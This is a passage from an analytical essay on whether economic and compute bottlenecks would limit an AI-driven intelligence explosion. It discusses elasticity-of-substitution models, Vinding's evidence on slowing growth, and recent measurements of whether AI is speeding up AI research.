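So the gain can still be very large even when weak links limit it. Even at 0.3, research could go 27 times as fast if people had to do only a tenth of the tasks.

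Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and conclude that partial automation could raise output enormously, even if only once. They think only an elasticity below about a third would prevent this, and they consider values that low implausible. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is just below that threshold. They justify it on the grounds that firms can change which tasks they automate, so estimates from real economies overstate how well one fixed set of tasks can substitute for another.

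For AI research, the closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines whether more thinking by researchers can replace computing power for experiments. In their main model, it can do so quite easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, the elasticity of substitution between the two is about zero, so extra thinking is nearly useless without extra computing power. The two models therefore imply opposite answers to the question in the title, and Whitfill and Wu had little data.

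### What a better mind does about a bottleneck

All these ceilings depend on something staying fixed. In the model with two inputs, unlimited intelligence gives an output of 2M, so anything that increases M raises the ceiling. If tools and materials improve by 2 percent a year, M is about 2.2 times as large after forty years and 7 times as large after a century. If a better mind increases the rate to 5 percent, M is 7 times as large after forty years and about 130 times as large after a century. Over a long enough period, this faster improvement raises output much more than the initial doubling does.

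This is the strongest reply to the bottleneck view, because an intelligent person would work on the bottleneck. Someone who lacked a flat plate could make one by comparing three rough plates and scraping them flat, and someone without an accurately bored air pump could use mercury in blown glass instead. The scraping and glassblowing would take time, but over forty years the native would have improved the workshop.

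A new method can also replace a scarce input with a plentiful one, which in the formula is like raising the elasticity, σ. So σ partly reflects how ingenious people have been, and an estimate from an economy run by ordinary minds may be too low for one with much better minds. It may instead be too high if the remaining tasks are the ones nobody has found a way around.

M includes other people's labour, which a persuasive mind can recruit. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that persuasion would get a superintelligence very far. His *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* uses the example of clean water for cities in poor countries. Engineers already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to the roadworks, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. He concludes that a superintelligent machine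 might understand these problems but could not overcome them.

His example supports a weaker conclusion. Many cities got good water systems despite opposition, and the people who built them needed skill at bargaining, persuading and planning, which are cognitive abilities too. A better negotiator might find a deal that others had missed, but people would still have to agree to it, and they may take years to do so or refuse altogether. Fukuyama adds, much as Kelly does, that designers will always have to build things and watch them fail, though a better designer would fail less often.

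In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the main issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve minds or computers, and whether that gain is enough to make a bigger improvement next time. He has compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average and dies out if it sets off fewer. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it expects, so that people could check it against history. Critics such as Naam expect the curve to flatten as other inputs run short.

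### From Alexandria to AI

The writers in this debate are mostly interested in AI, and Alexandria is only a partial guide to that, mainly because AI arrives in a world that already has laboratories, factories and written records. The native would have spent a lifetime trying to get a good vacuum and a reliable supply of wire. An AI with money can buy vacuum pumps, wire and pure silicon from a catalogue, and hire people who know how to use them.

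An AI can also run as many copies, so it would have the advantages of both the smarter population and the fast mind. It does not have to die after forty working years, so "not in one lifetime" has no obvious equivalent for an AI. Engineers, or the AI itself, can also change its design.

But a newcomer to Alexandria would have had the advantage that hardly anyone there was looking for new inventions, so ideas such as the telescope remained available for centuries. Today millions of researchers are looking, so an AI would probably find fewer simple, valuable ideas that everyone had missed.

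It would also eventually run out of things to do with existing equipment. Then, much like the native, it would need an instrument that nobody had built yet. The length of the delay would depend on the instrument, as it did in Alexandria.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), researchers at the institute Epoch AI complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. They suggest studying this difficulty by choosing one technology and defining it precisely, for example a probe that copies itself in other star systems. Researchers would then state their assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and whether they have robots, and estimate how long the technology would take to develop or what resources it would need.

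Epoch AI argues that engineers have looked ahead successfully in this way before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel, but not gunpowder, could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that such a rocket was possible, not when someone would build one.

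Epoch knows of only one public study of the kind it has in mind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. A system that doubled every eight weeks would grow about 90-fold in a year. This matters because Vinding expects two bottlenecks, energy and hardware, to hold up growth if software development suddenly becomes much faster. By assuming abundant robots, Binder takes much of the hardware for granted. His result suggests that energy need not be a lasting bottleneck once robots are plentiful, but someone still has to estimate how quickly factories could produce them.

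### Checking Vinding's evidence

Apart from unchanged brains, Vinding's main evidence for Model 2 is that economic growth has slowed. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. It has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and he finds no earlier period in which growth was slower after three doublings than before them. Computers became vastly better than people at arithmetic and memory over the same period, so he argues that growth should have risen if cognitive ability were the main bottleneck. He also notes that world energy use has grown more slowly in recent decades, and that by the early 2020s the fastest supercomputers were about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied.

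The world economy was still growing by about 3 percent in 2025, so events had not contradicted him on that point. The slowdown is ambiguous, though, because slower population growth explains part of it, and Jones points out that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year for 150 years. The weak-link models explain Vinding's evidence best, but they also create a more serious problem for him. They imply that machines can be superhuman at many tasks for decades without much effect on growth, and that the big gains come only when few human tasks are left. If that is right, the lack of an explosion so far is weak evidence about what would happen after nearly complete automation, which is the future he is arguing about.

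Vinding made more specific predictions about AI in notes added in March 2023 and updated until September 2024. He suggested that growth in the computing used for the largest AI models might already have peaked, and expected it to keep slowing. He cited an estimate that if growth continued at its average rate since 2012, a single model would cost more than annual US GDP soon after 2026. He also expected shortages of memory capacity and good training text, and thought AI capabilities would probably improve more slowly within a few years.

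Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though they warn that information about models since 2024 is scarce. They also report that the world's total capacity of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. So Vinding was right that the most extreme extrapolation would fail, but computing for AI has kept growing at a pace few other industries have matched.

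His prediction about capabilities looks doubtful too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than nineteen months before Cunningham and colleagues published their paper. By their estimates, gaining 16 points without better methods would take about twelve times as much computing. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of the slowdown he expected.

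### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham, an economist at the AI-testing organisation METR, and his colleagues also ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Their question is close to Yudkowsky's about reinvestment, and they try to answer it with data.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how much the efficiency of AI methods grows for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1. Another is how much capability rises when methods become more efficient. Measured with the Epoch index, they put this at about 6.5. The last is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and hardly anyone has measured it. For the product to exceed 1, it must be more than

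1/6.5 ≈ 0.15.

So each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15 percent a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. They conclude that progress was probably not self-sustaining over this period, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

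The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Self-reported speed-ups are also unreliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, when the tools were much weaker, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

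Other measurements have different weaknesses. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. This shows how much the company now relies on AI, but not how much its research benefits. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. That comes closer to measuring judgement, though completing a project takes more than choosing well at one point in it.

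The 9 percent figure is also an average, so if AI was little help for most of the period and then became very useful, the latest models might be much closer to the threshold than that figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been growing, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even then, other inputs could slow it down again. If a program has two necessary parts and AI improves only one, the other eventually takes nearly all the computing, which is Amdahl's law again. They expect AI to improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in programming and some mathematics, and more slowly where testing an idea requires a large experiment. Those experiments need data centres, and in the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20.
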